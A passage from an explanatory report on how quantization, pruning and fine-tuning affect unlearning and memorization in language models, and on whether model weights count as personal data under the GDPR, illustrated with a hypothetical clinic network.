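
One remedy is to change the weights more. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, raises the learning rate tenfold but changes only the parts of the model most strongly connected with the unwanted text. When used with gradient ascent and output matching, SURE cut the 4-bit extraction score for Harry Potter from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the retrained model's 13.6, but it also cut the score on material the model should have kept from 51.3 to 35.5. With a different retain objective, it reduced the score on a factual quiz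 from 6.7 to zero. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method is very sensitive to its settings.

Khan and Sohel build rounding into unlearning. At each training step, their method calculates the forgetting loss for both the rounded and unrounded weights. Across three runs, accuracy on questions about the material to be forgotten stayed around 4%, both at full precision and after simulated 4-bit rounding. But accuracy on questions about the material to be kept was only about 4.5%, compared with 52.1% for ordinary gradient ascent, so the model had lost nearly everything it was supposed to keep. Khan and Sohel present the result as proof that durable forgetting is possible, not as a system ready for use.

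The paper also concludes that no tested configuration combined strong forgetting, useful retained knowledge and resistance to 4-bit rounding. However, one of its runs met all three of its thresholds. That run used SalUn's published settings, and its accuracy was 1.3% on the unwanted questions, 56.4% on the retained ones and 4.4% on the unwanted ones after simulated 4-bit rounding. Two other runs narrowly missed. The trade-off may therefore be less rigid than the paper suggests.

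Sadhu and colleagues' method, MANSU, first identifies the layers that seem to produce the unwanted answers and changes only those. After training, it enlarges any change too small to survive rounding. Llama's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 76.3% to 43.0%. Quantizing the model to 4 bits strengthened the forgetting, lowering accuracy further to 39.0%. Its MMLU score fell by only 3 points.

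However, 39% is well above chance, and the method had less effect on Qwen, whose accuracy fell from 80.3% to 61.7% and then to 58.1%. The mathematical guarantee covers only one 4-bit format and weights close to zero, which make up about 65% of the weights in the selected layers. It ensures that the rounded weights differ from the original model's, which does not prove that the information is gone.

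Other methods try to keep small disturbances from reversing the forgetting. *QUAIL* (2026) reports recovery above 80% for standard methods in some settings, and instead trains for a wider margin in the scores from which the model chooses its next token. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports 4-bit extraction scores on MUSE of 5.79 for news, up 4.69 points from full precision, and 0.87 for books, essentially unchanged. The question-answering score for news rose more, by 9.43 points to 28.80. These recoveries are much smaller than those Zhang and colleagues found, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem considerably, at least on this benchmark.

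### When compression reduces memorization

Quantization also weakens a model's memory of its training text, even as it cancels the unlearning that suppressed part of that text. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the extraction score for Harry Potter fell from 99.8 to 85.3 when the original model, which had undergone no unlearning, was quantized to 4 bits.

*Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) measured the weakening in Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. Sasi took 64-token passages that each model was known to have memorized, supplied the first half and checked whether the model reproduced the second half exactly. The model with 1 billion weights completed 83.0% of the passages at 16 bits, 82.6% at 8 bits and 59.6% at 4 bits. About 72% of the passages extractable at 16 bits could still be extracted at 4 bits, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text fell by only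 about 4%.

In smaller models, 39% survived at 160 million weights and 27% at 410 million. Sasi concludes that survival grows with size and expects larger models to keep more. Three models with an uneven trend are weak evidence for this, but the results show that 4-bit quantization does not substitute for erasure.

Pruning can have a stronger effect. In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) removed 35% or 45% of the weights in a 12-billion-weight Pythia model. On average, the pruned model reproduced 1.4% of 5,000 training sequences, down from 2.2%, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by about 10%. When they pruned only the attention layers, which let a model draw on earlier words, the share reproduced fell to 0.8%, but perplexity rose by about 45%.

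Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed parts of the model more selectively, switching off 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL and keeping those that mattered for predicting a collection of Wikipedia articles. The number of memorized sequences the model reproduced fell from 5,540 to 473, while its predictions on that collection improved slightly. Across three models, the number of reproduced sequences fell by 44% to 94%. They say the method does not guarantee privacy, because they tested only the model's single most likely continuation. Longer prompts or random sampling might still extract the text.

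### Can a test still detect past use?

Membership inference, which tries to tell whether an item was in a model's training data, is less sensitive to ordinary quantization. *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Fu, Li and Wang, 2026) tests eight attacks on models that classify images or tables of data. On one image model, a leading attack was right 87.1% of the time at full precision, where guessing would give 50%. At 4 bits, it was right between 81.4% and 87.0% of the time for five quantization methods and 70.2% for a sixth. Against most 2-bit versions, the attacks did little better than guessing, but some of those models could barely classify anything.

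The loss of quality may not always be so severe. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Bits for Privacy*, also found little protection at 4 bits, but much more when each weight could take only three values. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, their attack identified 37.65% of one model's training images at full precision and 0.31% in the most compressed version. Classification accuracy fell from 70.2% to 62.4%. Zhang, Qu and colleagues rounded only the weights, while Fu and colleagues also rounded the intermediate results, which may explain why the models in *Bits for Privacy* lost less quality. Both studies used small classifiers, so the figures may not apply to language models.

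Pruning can make it harder to detect whether a record was in a model's training data, but retraining afterwards can make it easier. *Against Membership Inference Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that its pruning method lowered attack accuracy by up to 13.6%. *GECKO* (2020) reports a similar benefit from pruning alone, but retraining the pruned model to restore its accuracy made membership easier to detect than in the original model. Engineers commonly retrain after heavy pruning, so a finished model may not have this benefit.

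Publishing both the original and compressed versions of a model can increase exposure further. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes earlier work, CompLeak, in which attackers were better able to tell whether a record was in the training data when they combined information from the two models. Anyone who obtained the clinic network's altered model could do this, because the original is available for download.

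### Who can check whether the data has returned?

The clinic network's fine-tuning adds a separate risk, because fine-tuning can restore forgotten answers even when the training examples don't contain them. Khan and Sohel trained their unlearned models for 50 steps on 200 unrelated examples from Alpaca. Accuracy on the questions the models were meant to forget rose from 2.8% to 43.6% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, and from 1.1% to 22.2% for the one unlearned with SalUn.

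The network would struggle to find out whether either change had brought back the named person's data. An extraction test requires the original passage, and a question-answering test requires the person's identity. A developer that has just erased someone's data has good reason not to give those details to everyone who downloads the model.

The developer is better placed to test for recovery before release, while it still has the data needed for unlearning. Khan and Sohel recommend testing at 4 bits before declaring a model GDPR-compliant. The developer could test the most common formats and add a short round of fine-tuning on harmless text. It could not test every file users might create, and Kaya's experiments on refusals showed that two files with the same number of bits can behave differently.

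## Is a model personal data, and can altering it change the answer?

A model's weights are personal data if someone could, with reasonable effort, extract information about an identifiable person from them. Under EU guidance, this depends on the particular model and who can access it. Compression adds no information about anyone, so if a 4-bit copy of a downloadable model readily produces a person's data, the released weights were probably never anonymous. Fine-tuning on personal data, by contrast, can add new information about people to the weights.

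### Why the answer matters

The GDPR treats information as personal data if it concerns someone whose identity is known or could be worked out. It does not apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, anyone deciding whether a person is identifiable must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or somebody else to identify them.

If a model's weights are anonymous, an organization can store, copy and compress the file without the GDPR applying to it. The GDPR would still cover a patient's details in a prompt, personal data in an answer, and the notes used for fine-tuning. If the weights contain personal data, even storing the file counts as processing, and someone must be responsible for it as controller. A person could then ask to have their data erased from the model itself, not just filtered from its answers.

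### The European Data Protection Board's test

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. National authorities had no common position. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such a model can fall within the definition.

Some models exist to supply personal data, such as one fine-tuned on recordings to imitate a particular person's voice. These cannot be anonymous. For all other models, authorities must decide case by case, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to release it. A model is anonymous only if both of these likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data the developer used in training:

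- that someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model;
- that someone obtains such data through queries, intentionally or not.

Because the test protects every individual, it is much stricter than one based on the averages researchers usually report. A model that reproduces only one training passage in a thousand would still fail if that passage contained someone's home address and a user could extract it with ordinary effort.

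Authorities should consider the cost and time needed to obtain personal data from the model, the available technology, the nature of the training data and any extra information the person trying might have. An authority may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use, because an unknown number of people can try an unknown range of methods on a public model. Authorities should also consider direct access to the model and its unintended reuse or disclosure.

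The EDPB lists evidence that an authority may examine when a controller claims that a model is anonymous:

| Evidence | What the authority looks for |
|---|---|
| Training sources | Steps to avoid or limit the collection of personal data |
| Data preparation | Filtering, data minimization, and use of anonymous or pseudonymized data |
| Training method | Techniques that stop the model fitting individual examples too closely, and privacy techniques such as differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record |
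| Output controls | Measures that make personal data less likely to appear in answers |
| Engineering checks | Audits and code reviews that confirm the developer built the model as planned |
| Attack tests | Results for membership inference, reproduction of training text and other known attacks, with details of who ran the tests, when and how |
| Documentation | Risk assessments, the data protection officer's advice, measures taken throughout the model's life, and what the developer told deploying organizations about remaining risks |

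No item on the list is decisive. A successful test shows resistance only to the attacks it covered, and output controls may offer no protection against someone who has the weights. A controller needs evidence to support a claim of anonymity. If an authority cannot confirm from that evidence that the measures were effective, it may find that the controller has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

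Unlearning has no separate entry, but a developer could document it as one of the measures taken during the model's life. The EDPB mentions it elsewhere as a way to reduce the effect on individuals, and refers cautiously to techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data".

### Hamburg's opposing view

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, a German regional authority reached a very different conclusion. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), that language models store no personal data.

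The technical argument starts with tokens. Software splits the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anybody. During training, the model learns how such fragments relate. After "Mü", for example, "ller" may be more likely than "he", which would make *Mühe*, German for "effort". The Commissioner regards this as a pattern in the language, not as information about a woman called Mia Müller. By contrast, the identifiers that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, are meant to identify a particular device or car and, through it, a person. The Commissioner also rejects a comparison with encryption, because no key can restore the complete training text from the weights.

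The paper also relies on EU case law, which disregards means of identification that are illegal or disproportionately demanding in time, cost and labor. The Hamburg Commissioner suggests that extraction attacks may be both. They take expertise, and an attacker needs the original training data, which developers rarely publish, to check whether the model reproduced real text or made it up. One research team put the cost of an attack at $200, but the Commissioner replies that this paid only for 25 million queries, not for the experts' time or for comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

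If the Commissioner is right, data-protection law would not apply to a language model file that an organization keeps on its server. People's rights would cover only the inputs and outputs of the system built around the model. Even so, the Commissioner advises organizations that run models locally to keep the developer's safeguards and add their own filters against extraction.

### The reply from memorization

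The token argument is based on how a model encodes text, but a similar description would fit any text file. A computer stores the name Mia Müller as numbers that stand for single letters, which carry even less meaning than "Mü". The important question is whether information about the person can be extracted. In the memorization experiments described earlier, a Pythia model completed most of a set of training passages word for word, which takes far more than general information about which fragments go together.

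Other German authorities have also departed from Hamburg's position. The federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said when opening a consultation that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The authority in Baden-Württemberg thinks a person may be identifiable from numbers that encode data, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The EDPB accepts that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

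Hamburg's argument about effort is stronger. The researchers chose those Pythia passages because they knew the model had memorized them. If the training text mentions a person only once, recovering that mention may be practically impossible. This supports finding a particular model anonymous after examining it, but it doesn't support exempting every language model.

The argument is also weaker for downloadable weights. People who run a copy on their own computers can prompt it as often as they like without having to bypass anyone's safeguards. An accurate home address can harm someone even if nobody compares it with the training data.

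### Whose abilities count?

The same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice of the EU confirmed this in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), a case about written comments, not AI.

The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It labeled each comment with a random code and passed 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the Board could match the codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for EU institutions, found that the Board should have told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte might receive their data.

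The Court held that such pseudonymized data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who has it. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the safeguards nor identify who wrote them by cross-checking other information. They were still personal data for the Board, which held the key. The Court was interpreting the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, which it reads in the same way as the GDPR.

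Under the judgment, data that seems impersonal can also become personal when its holder makes it available to people who have reasonable means of identifying someone. It is then personal data for those people and, indirectly, for the holder.

Deloitte had the coded comments without the key to the names, whereas a model that reproduces a passage from its training text may reproduce the name too. Organizations that hold the same weights differ mainly in their ability to extract the passage. A developer that kept its training text knows which prompts to try, while a hospital usually does not.

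*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the law firm Vischer, proposes judging a model from the perspective of the people who write its inputs and can see its outputs. This works well for a private system with known users, but a developer that publishes weights has to consider a much larger group, including people with more skill or background knowledge than the typical user.

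### Does compression end a model's anonymity?

Suppose a developer tests a model at full precision, finds no personal data in its answers and publishes the weights. A model consumer then quantizes them to 4 bits, and the compressed model reproduces someone's medical history. The compressed copy is clearly not anonymous, because its users can obtain personal data through ordinary queries. It is harder to settle whether the released weights are anonymous.

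On one view, the released weights were anonymous, and the model consumer turned them into personal data by changing them. This view fits the developer's test results.

However, rounding adds no information, so whatever the compressed copy reproduces was already recoverable from the released file. Quantizing the model and then prompting it is, in effect, a method of extraction. The EDPB's test covers every method that people are reasonably likely to use, and quantization is quick and common. The test also includes personal data that people obtain by accident. If quantizing a model readily reveals someone's data, the released weights were not anonymous, and the developer's full-precision test failed to detect the problem.

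The same reasoning applies to light fine-tuning on unrelated text, which brought back forgotten answers in Khan and Sohel's experiment. That text did not contain the answers, so the model must have retained much of what it needed to produce them.

This conclusion is an inference from the EDPB's criteria, because its discussion of anonymity does not mention compression. The Irish authority asked what might cause a model to "no longer be considered anonymous", but wanted an answer only if the EDPB decided that trained models always fall outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB decided otherwise and did not address the question.

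Fine-tuning on personal data, unlike rounding a model's weights, can turn an anonymous model into personal data. For example, a modifier that trains a model on patient records may add diagnoses that were never in the released weights. The original developer could not have tested for this change.

The evidence is against relying on compression to make a model anonymous. In Sasi's experiment, the largest Pythia model still reproduced most of its memorized passages when compressed to 4 bits.

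### How much must the original developer foresee?

A developer that publishes weights and claims they are anonymous should therefore test them in common compressed formats and after a little ordinary fine-tuning, but it does not have to foresee every possible change. Failure in a widely used 4-bit format would count heavily against a claim of anonymity, much more than failure in an experimental format that hardly anyone uses.

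What a developer should foresee also changes over time. The EDPB refers to both the technology available at the time of processing and later technological developments. A developer might reasonably have overlooked the effect of quantization on unlearning before Zhang and colleagues published their results in 2024, but not when releasing an unlearned model in December 2026. An assessment can also go out of date while the weights are still available for download.

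Because the experiments on recovery at 4 bits disagree, a developer cannot rely on published results and has to test its own model.

A license that forbids extracting personal data would help only a little. The EDPB treats legal safeguards as part of the context, but a license cannot stop a compressed model from accidentally producing someone's data.

If the developer keeps the weights and sells access, customers cannot compress the model themselves, so this method of extraction is much less likely unless the weights leak. If the developer runs a compressed version for customers, it should test that version.

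Regulators also disagree about how much unlearning must achieve. The EDPB includes membership inference among the attacks that developers might test. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, such a test could still detect that the Harry Potter novels had been in the training data after unlearning. The Hamburg Commissioner objects that membership inference indicates only whether a developer probably used a record, not whether the model stores it. That is a fair point about storage, but a developer's use of someone's record can itself be sensitive, so a model that no longer reproduces the record may still reveal something about the person.

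### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as the lawyer Steven Millendorf explains in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the policy blog Truth on the Market, describes the proposed definition as an "entity-relative" test, meaning that the same information could be personal data for one organization but not for another. The proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026.

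The Court of Justice already allows for that difference, but it also considers what recipients can do. A test limited to the holder's own abilities could let a developer publish weights without considering what more skilled users might extract. Such a test would not necessarily excuse a developer that ignored the effects of compression, because the developer could easily do the compression.

In October 2026, the governments of the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that rejects the new definition and keeps the current one (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, IAPP). The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had also opposed the change. But the governments' position does include new wording on pseudonymization and on when someone is identifiable (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, The Brussels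 Times, 2026).

That wording could still affect how authorities read the existing definition. In its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi objected to an explanatory passage in an earlier draft. It feared the passage would encourage organizations to treat too much pseudonymized data as outside the GDPR.

When the governments announced their position, the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own, and negotiations could not begin until it did. The current definition therefore still applies in December 2026. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, examines more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament proposed to the GDPR and online-privacy parts of the package.

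### California's approach

Under California's Assembly Bill 1008, a 2024 law, personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it. Hamburg's token argument would be weak there because the law's wording concerns what a system can output, not how the model encodes it.

Bloomberg Law reported in August 2024 that Hamburg's view could split the US and EU approaches (*Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*). The EDPB's opinion has since brought EU guidance closer to California's position, although the EU test also considers how likely someone is to obtain the data and how much effort that would take.

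The California wording appears to cover a 4-bit system that can output a person's data. It is less clear whether it also covers a full-precision system that cannot output the data until someone compresses it. The EDPB's test is clearer on this point because it takes into account what people are reasonably likely to do with the weights.

### Is the clinic network's model personal data?

The developer in the clinic example has not shown that its released model is anonymous. It tested the full-precision model for one named person's data, but the EDPB's standard covers everyone whose data was in the training text and every reasonably likely method of extracting it. The clinic network should not rely on that test to treat the downloaded weights as anonymous.

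Quantizing the model does not improve the network's position. If the named person's data returns, the compressed weights contain personal data about that person. This is true even if the network had never heard of the person, because the model's answer might include the name. If the data does not return, the weights may still contain other people's data.

Fine-tuning on clinical notes gives the healthcare network a more immediate reason to treat the model as personal data, because the weights may now contain information about its own patients. The network should assume they do unless it removed all identifying information from the notes beforehand or can show that nobody is reasonably likely to extract patients' information from the finished model.

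Using the model to rank emergency patients does not change what the weights contain, but supplying it to other clinics lets their staff query it. Those staff may recognize a patient from details that the network's engineers could not link to anyone, so the network has to consider what the clinics could learn from the model as well as what it could learn itself.

The answer could be different for a network that quantized the model without fine-tuning it. If the developer had good evidence that the model was anonymous for everyone in the training data, including tests of the same 4-bit format, the quantized weights might well be anonymous too. The GDPR would then apply to the patient details that staff entered and to any personal data in the model's answers, but not to the model file.

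## What must a data controller do when it compresses or fine-tunes a model?

An organization that compresses or fine-tunes a model for its own purposes is normally the controller for any personal data it processes in doing so. It needs a legal basis for that processing, has to check how the developer trained the model, and should test the altered copy before using it. If the copy reveals someone's data, the organization must handle that person's erasure request itself, even if the developer believed it had removed the data.

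### How a model consumer becomes a controller

To identify the controller, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looks for whoever makes the "overarching decisions" about personal data, such as which types to use, where to get them and why. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a 2024 consultation on the AI supply chain, gives the example of a law firm that uses a language model to summarize legal documents. The firm decides the purpose and context of the processing, although it had no part in training the model. UK law defines a controller in essentially the same way as the EU's GDPR.

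Modifying a model makes the case stronger. The ICO expects that organizations that modify openly available models on their own computers will usually set their own purposes, independently of any agreement with the developer. They are then separate controllers. For the clinic example, this suggests the following roles:

| Activity | Personal data involved | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Training and publishing the original model | Data in the training text, and in the weights if they retain any | Developer |
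| Ranking emergency patients | Details that staff enter and the model's answers | Clinic network |
| Fine-tuning | Patients' data in the clinical notes | Clinic network |
| Storing, quantizing and running the weights | Any personal data in the weights | Clinic network, for its own copy |
| Supplying the altered model to other clinics | Any personal data in the altered weights | Clinic network for the supply, and each clinic for its own use |

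The healthcare network is responsible for patient details and clinical notes regardless of what the model's weights contain. It may also be responsible for the weights, depending on what is in them, and that responsibility can extend to data about people the network has never heard of. This follows from the network's choice to download, keep and run the file, and the developer cannot delete the network's copy, though the result may seem harsh.

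The GDPR exempts individuals acting for purely personal or household purposes. Someone who quantizes a model at home to plan family holidays has none of the duties described here. The exemption does not cover clinics or companies, and an individual who uploads the compressed file for anyone to download can no longer rely on it.

### Is quantizing a model "processing"?

The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, such as storage, alteration, use or erasure. Quantization software reads a model's weights, rounds them and saves a new file. If the weights contain personal data, quantizing them easily fits this definition.

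Compressing a model that contains personal data counts as processing that data, even if the engineers only want a smaller file, never look up anyone's data and do not know that the file contains any. The definition of processing depends on the operation, not on the engineers' interest in the people concerned. A company that compresses a backup of its customer database likewise processes personal data, even if nobody opens the backup.

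It is less clear whether quantization "alters" personal data in the legal sense. Rounding changes the weights, but someone may still be able to extract exactly the same passage from them. The question matters little, because storing the new file is processing anyway.

If the weights are anonymous, rounding them is not processing of personal data. But the clinic network would still process patients' data if it used its clinical notes as the sample text that guides the rounding. Using invented or properly anonymized text would avoid this.

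The network does not necessarily need a separate legal basis each time it compresses the model. If it compresses the model only to run it for triage, one assessment could cover both the compression and the triage. But the ICO warns against grouping activities that carry distinct risks, so the assessment should specifically consider whether 4-bit compression could restore erased data.

### When a developer or host shares responsibility

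Two organizations are joint controllers if they decide together why and how to process the same data. A processor follows a controller's instructions, though it can make everyday technical decisions. The ICO stresses that the facts determine these roles, whatever the contract says.

In one of the ICO's scenarios, a company sends its customers' data to a developer, which uses the data to fine-tune a private version of its own model. If the company has real influence over the main decisions, it is the controller and the developer is its processor. If the company has little influence but the two organizations' purposes and means are inextricably linked, they are joint controllers. If the developer later uses what people type into the private version to train its base model, it is a controller for that training because it is acting for its own purposes.

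Developers who keep their weights private objected to this approach. The ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* reports that they accepted responsibility for training but argued that they are only processors once a customer uses the model. One industry body feared that joint control would let the stronger party push its obligations onto the weaker one and might delay replies to people who ask for their data.

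The ICO kept its position. The developer chooses the training data, model design and safeguards, and those choices partly determine how the model later processes data. Joint controllers also need not share every duty equally. The ICO has the better argument for closed models, because a customer that cannot inspect the weights has little control over them. Its argument is much weaker for downloadable weights, because the modifier can change nearly everything without the developer knowing.

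A hosting company that compresses a model for its customers is harder to classify as a controller or a processor. The ICO lets a processor choose hardware and computing resources, and rounding the weights to fit a cheaper machine looks like such a choice. But if the rounding brings back personal data, the host has changed what its customers process without asking them. A customer should therefore find out what precision the host runs the model at and include it in its instructions to the host.

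A developer may also have no role in a customer's processing. The ICO says this is possible where the developer has only produced a product that others decide to use, for example if it did not train the model on personal data. The same should be true of people who write quantization software and never receive the files others compress with it. The GDPR encourages makers of such products to consider data protection in their designs, but it imposes its duties on controllers and processors.

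A developer that trained its model on personal data cannot avoid responsibility for the training in this way. If the weights it publishes contain personal data, the ICO regards publication as processing in its own right, which must be fair, lawful and transparent. The developer should erase or anonymize the data first. If it cannot, the ICO recommends controlling access to the model, for instance by offering it through an online service.

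### Finding a legal basis

The clinic network collected its notes to treat patients, and training a model is a different purpose. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists criteria for judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. Health data also falls under Article 9, which prohibits processing unless a specific exception applies. The Court of Justice has held that if an organization collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive.

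Jameson points out in *Mind the gap* that none of the exceptions fits the development of AI models neatly. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping would tolerate some sensitive data under four conditions, one of which is that the developer did not collect it intentionally. A network that deliberately trains on medical records therefore could not rely on those guidelines. It would need patients' explicit consent or another exception, perhaps in national health or research law, unless it anonymized the records first. Replacing names with invented ones is a useful precaution, but a rare diagnosis combined with a date and a town may still identify someone.

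For the weights themselves, a private company would probably rely on its legitimate interests as the legal basis. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted in final form in November, set three conditions for this. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary, meaning no less intrusive method would reasonably work as well. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. The company must assess and document all this before it starts.

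Saving memory is a lawful and concrete interest, but the necessity test could limit how far a company compresses a model. If tests showed that a 4-bit copy reveals personal data and an 8-bit copy does not, and the company's computers could run either, the 4-bit copy would be hard to justify. A public hospital cannot rely on legitimate interests for its official tasks, so it would need another basis, such as a public-interest task set out in law.

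### What if the developer trained the model unlawfully?

A modifier may do everything properly with a model whose developer had no legal basis for using people's data. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 considers three situations:

| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The weights retain personal data, and the developer uses the model itself | Authorities decide case by case. An order to delete the data would also stop the developer from using it later |
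| The weights retain personal data, and another controller uses the model | Authorities examine both controllers, and ask whether the second one properly assessed how the developer built the model |
| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR does not apply to the model's operation if it involves no personal data. Data that users enter later needs its own legal basis, which the unlawful training should not affect |

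A modifier of a downloaded model is usually in the second situation. The EDPB expects it to make an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully. The assessment should cover the source of the data, including whether it was a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. If such a finding is public, the modifier could not plausibly claim that it didn't know about the infringement.

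How thorough the assessment must be depends on the risk to the people whose data the developer used. A bakery that uses a model to write advertisements would need to do less than a clinic network that gives an altered copy to other clinics. Orrick's *EDBP Opinion on AI Models and Personal Data Has Implications* (2025) advises organizations that deploy models to document their assessment, and developers to document the information and help they provide. It suggests that the two discuss this before signing a contract. Someone who downloads free weights usually has no such discussion and must rely on what the developer has published.

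Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to sign a declaration that the system complies with EU data-protection law. The EDPB says authorities may take the declaration into account, but it is the provider's own statement and does not prove that the system complies.

If the modifier relies on legitimate interests, the unlawful training also counts in the balance between its interests and those of the people affected. The EDPB would consider how serious the infringement was and whether the developer added filters or access limits that the later controller cannot circumvent. This second factor rarely helps with downloadable weights, because whoever runs them can leave out a filter, and compression may undo a safeguard the developer built into the weights through unlearning.

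Compression can also show that a modifier was wrong to believe that an unlawfully trained model was anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. If the 4-bit copy readily produces personal data, the modifier has to justify keeping the weights, and the developer's unlawful training counts against the modifier. A careful modifier would therefore ask for the developer's test results before relying on a claim of anonymity.

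### Duties that apply to the altered copy

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The EDPB notes that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate, because the model infers some of it statistically. A compressed model might mix up two patients' histories or give a real person an invented diagnosis. A general test score would not show these errors. The clinic network should ask the original and altered models the same questions about known patients and check the answers against the patients' records. This testing should follow the same confidentiality rules as the records.

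Under Articles 5(2) and 24, a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies. For an altered model, a useful record would include the original model's version, the compression method and settings, any sample text or fine-tuning data, and the test results. It should also identify the exact file, because two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently.

Article 25(1) of the GDPR requires data protection by design both when a controller chooses its methods and when it uses them. That includes choosing how many bits to use for each of the model's weights. The healthcare network cannot test for the people whose data the developer erased, because it does not know who they are. But it can prompt the original and compressed models for addresses, telephone numbers and medical histories, and look for personal details that only the compressed model reveals. It can also test whether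 the model reproduces the network's patient notes, since it has the originals.

The network's 4-bit model is harder to secure because, at about 4 GB, it fits on a memory stick that someone could carry out of the building. If fine-tuning has put patients' information into the weights, the network should restrict and log access to the file, as it would for a copy of the records. A separate LoRA add-on is smaller still and may hold most of what the model learned from the notes.

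Article 35 requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Large-scale use of health records to rank emergency patients meets that test. The assessment should describe the compressed and fine-tuned model that staff will use, not the one the developer tested, and the network should review the assessment when it retrains the model or changes its precision. The assessment should also establish how much doctors rely on the ranking, because Article 22 adds safeguards for decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

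People also have a right to know what data an organization holds about them. Nobody can search weights for a name, but the network can search its fine-tuning notes and its logs of prompts and answers. The GDPR relaxes some rights when a controller cannot identify the person in its data. According to HCR Law's *ICO guidance on generative AI*, the UK regulator does not want developers to rely too heavily on that rule and requires them to justify any use of it. A modifier that fine-tuned a model on named patients' records would find it hard to justify using the rule.

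### The named person complains

Suppose a nurse asks the clinic network's 4-bit model a routine question, and the answer includes the medical history of the person whose data the developer had unlearned. The person finds out, asks both the network and the developer to erase the data, and complains to the data protection authority.

The network must act on its own copy and cannot simply refer the person to the developer, because the right to erasure in Article 17 applies to the data that each controller holds. Unlawful processing is one ground for erasure (Article 17(1)(d)), and the network will struggle to show any legal basis for holding a stranger's medical history. It normally has one month to reply. It may also have to report the disclosure to the authority as a data breach, usually within 72 hours.

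The complaint at least gives the network the information it lacked before: a name, a prompt and the text the model produced. The EDPB recommends letting people report memorized data along with the circumstances that reveal it, so that the controller can reproduce the problem and consider unlearning. The network and the developer then have several options:

| Measure | Who can take it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
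| Filter the person's name out of the answers | Network | Quick, but leaves the data in the weights |
| Return to 8 bits or full precision | Network | May hide the data again, but leaves it recoverable |
| Unlearn the data again and test at 4 bits | Network or developer | May work, but can damage other abilities |
| Delete the copy and use another model | Network | Removes the data from the network's system |
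| Retrain without the person's data | Developer | Reliable, but costs as much as the original training |

The network should stop using the 4-bit copy, or at least filter its answers, while it looks for a lasting solution. If the network itself unlearns the data, it should do so after fine-tuning and then test the finished 4-bit file, because fine-tuning and compression can each reverse the unlearning. If the developer releases a corrected model, the network will have to compress, fine-tune and test that model too.

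It is unsettled whether a filter alone satisfies Article 17. The GDPR does not define erasure, and the EDPB lists filters among the safeguards for a model in use. But a filter leaves the data in the model file, and the other clinics could run that file without the filter, so it is a poor permanent solution for a model the network has passed on. Heaton (2026) reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the UK regulator still considers removing a person's details from a trained model an open problem, even after ten large developers made or promised changes to how they handle personal data.

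The developer has to act too. If ordinary quantization brings the data back, the developer published personal data when it released the weights. It should replace the released version with one that keeps the data out even at 4 bits. It would have a better defense if it had tested the common quantization formats and the data returned only after the network's fine-tuning. The person could still demand erasure from the network, whoever was at fault.

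### When the developer does not know who has the model

Under Article 19, a controller that erases data must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB says this may require a developer to notify the organizations that deploy its model. If the person the data is about asks, the controller must also identify the recipients.

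The clinic network knows which clinics received its altered model, so it must contact each of them. Each clinic is the controller for its own copy and must then replace or correct it. Telling the clinics that a new version is available would not be enough if they could reasonably take it for an optional upgrade.

The developer may know only that people have downloaded its model a million times, so it probably cannot notify them individually. But Article 17 also requires controllers that have made data public to take reasonable steps, considering the technology and the cost, to inform other controllers that the person has asked for erasure.

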